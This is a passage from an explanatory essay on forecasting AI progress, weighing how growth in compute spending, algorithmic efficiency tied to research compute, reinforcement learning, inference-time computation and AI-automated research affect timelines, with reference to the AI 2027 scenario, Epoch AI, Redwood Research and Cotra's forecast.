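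*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted far more abrupt change. But its compute forecast assumes that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold per year until the end of 2027, which is slower than the threefold growth Epoch AI has since measured. Its forecast for individual training runs was more aggressive. The scenario's fictional leading company builds data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times as much as Grok 4. The most dramatic progress in the scenario comes from AI systems that automate research.

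*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, by two of the scenario's writers, found that events were running behind the scenario. At the slower pace, the rapid climb to superintelligence would last from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The world's computing power grew faster than the scenario assumed, but AI progress was slower, which suggests that the total supply of chips did not hold progress back in 2025.

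### Algorithmic progress also needs compute

The worked example assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves by itself. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, so if spending slows, efficiency gains may slow too.

Whitfill and colleagues build this dependence into a model of time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Horizons and OpenAI's compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. If horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms depend on research compute, then steady growth in both kinds of compute implies that the logarithm of the horizon grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

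A slowdown in compute growth could delay advanced AI by years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extends the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, assuming it doubles every 170 days. On that trend, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, but the post also forecasts that compute growth will start to slow around then. In one projection by Whitfill and colleagues, based on OpenAI's compute plans, models reach the same milestone seven years later than they would if the trend continued.

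Applying the same idea to the worked example changes the result substantially. Assume that threefold efficiency gains go with 3.5-fold spending growth, and that the two slow down together:

| Growth in spending per year | Years to 1,000×, efficiency independent | Years to 1,000×, efficiency tied to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Doubles every two years | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| None | 4.6 | 10.4 |

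The last column probably exaggerates the delay. Researchers would keep the benefit of past experiments, so efficiency growth would slow gradually rather than at once. Companies can also stop expanding their largest training run while spending more on research, as they have recently done. Still, a forecaster who assumes flat budgets but constant efficiency growth will almost certainly predict advanced AI too early.

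### Is the largest run the right measure?

GPT-5 probably had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, which Redwood Research takes as evidence that OpenAI saw weaker returns from larger pre-training runs than from reinforcement learning. Models can also do better by computing for longer when they answer, which raises the cost of using them but not of training them. A forecast based on the largest training run misses the gains from both reinforcement learning and longer computation.

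One reply is to count these improvements as algorithmic efficiency, as Epoch AI does when it includes tuning after the main training in its estimate of a tenfold yearly gain. But much of that tuning requires compute, so a forecaster who combines the tenfold gain with the growth of total spending counts the spending on that compute twice.

Forecasts would do better to use spending on research and development instead of spending on the largest run. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about 4.9-fold in a year. With that figure and threefold efficiency gains, a thousandfold increase takes 2.2 years, compared with 2.9 at the 2.4-fold growth of the largest run. The difference is only eight months, but it would grow if record runs stalled while research budgets kept rising. Astral Codex Ten accepts that longer computation at the time of use sped up progress from 2024,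 but considers the effect small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude that Cotra's forecast had to cover.

### When AI does the research

Automated research could weaken the link between spending and progress. Cotra's update gives the example that if AI systems make the field work ten times faster, a problem that would have taken people ten years takes one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI has become more useful for AI research.

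A commenter on Cotra's update replied that this assumes a shortage of researchers. The commenter thought that many recent advances came from simple methods and a great deal of compute, and that removing the humans would not make the computers any faster. If so, automated researchers would soon run short of chips, and budgets would still limit how fast AI advanced. But better researchers might choose better experiments and get more out of the same chips.

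How much spending matters depends on the size of that effect. If automation raised the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to ninefold, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in 2.7 years with no growth in spending. This is almost as fast as it would grow with 3.5-fold spending growth and today's assumed rate of algorithmic progress.
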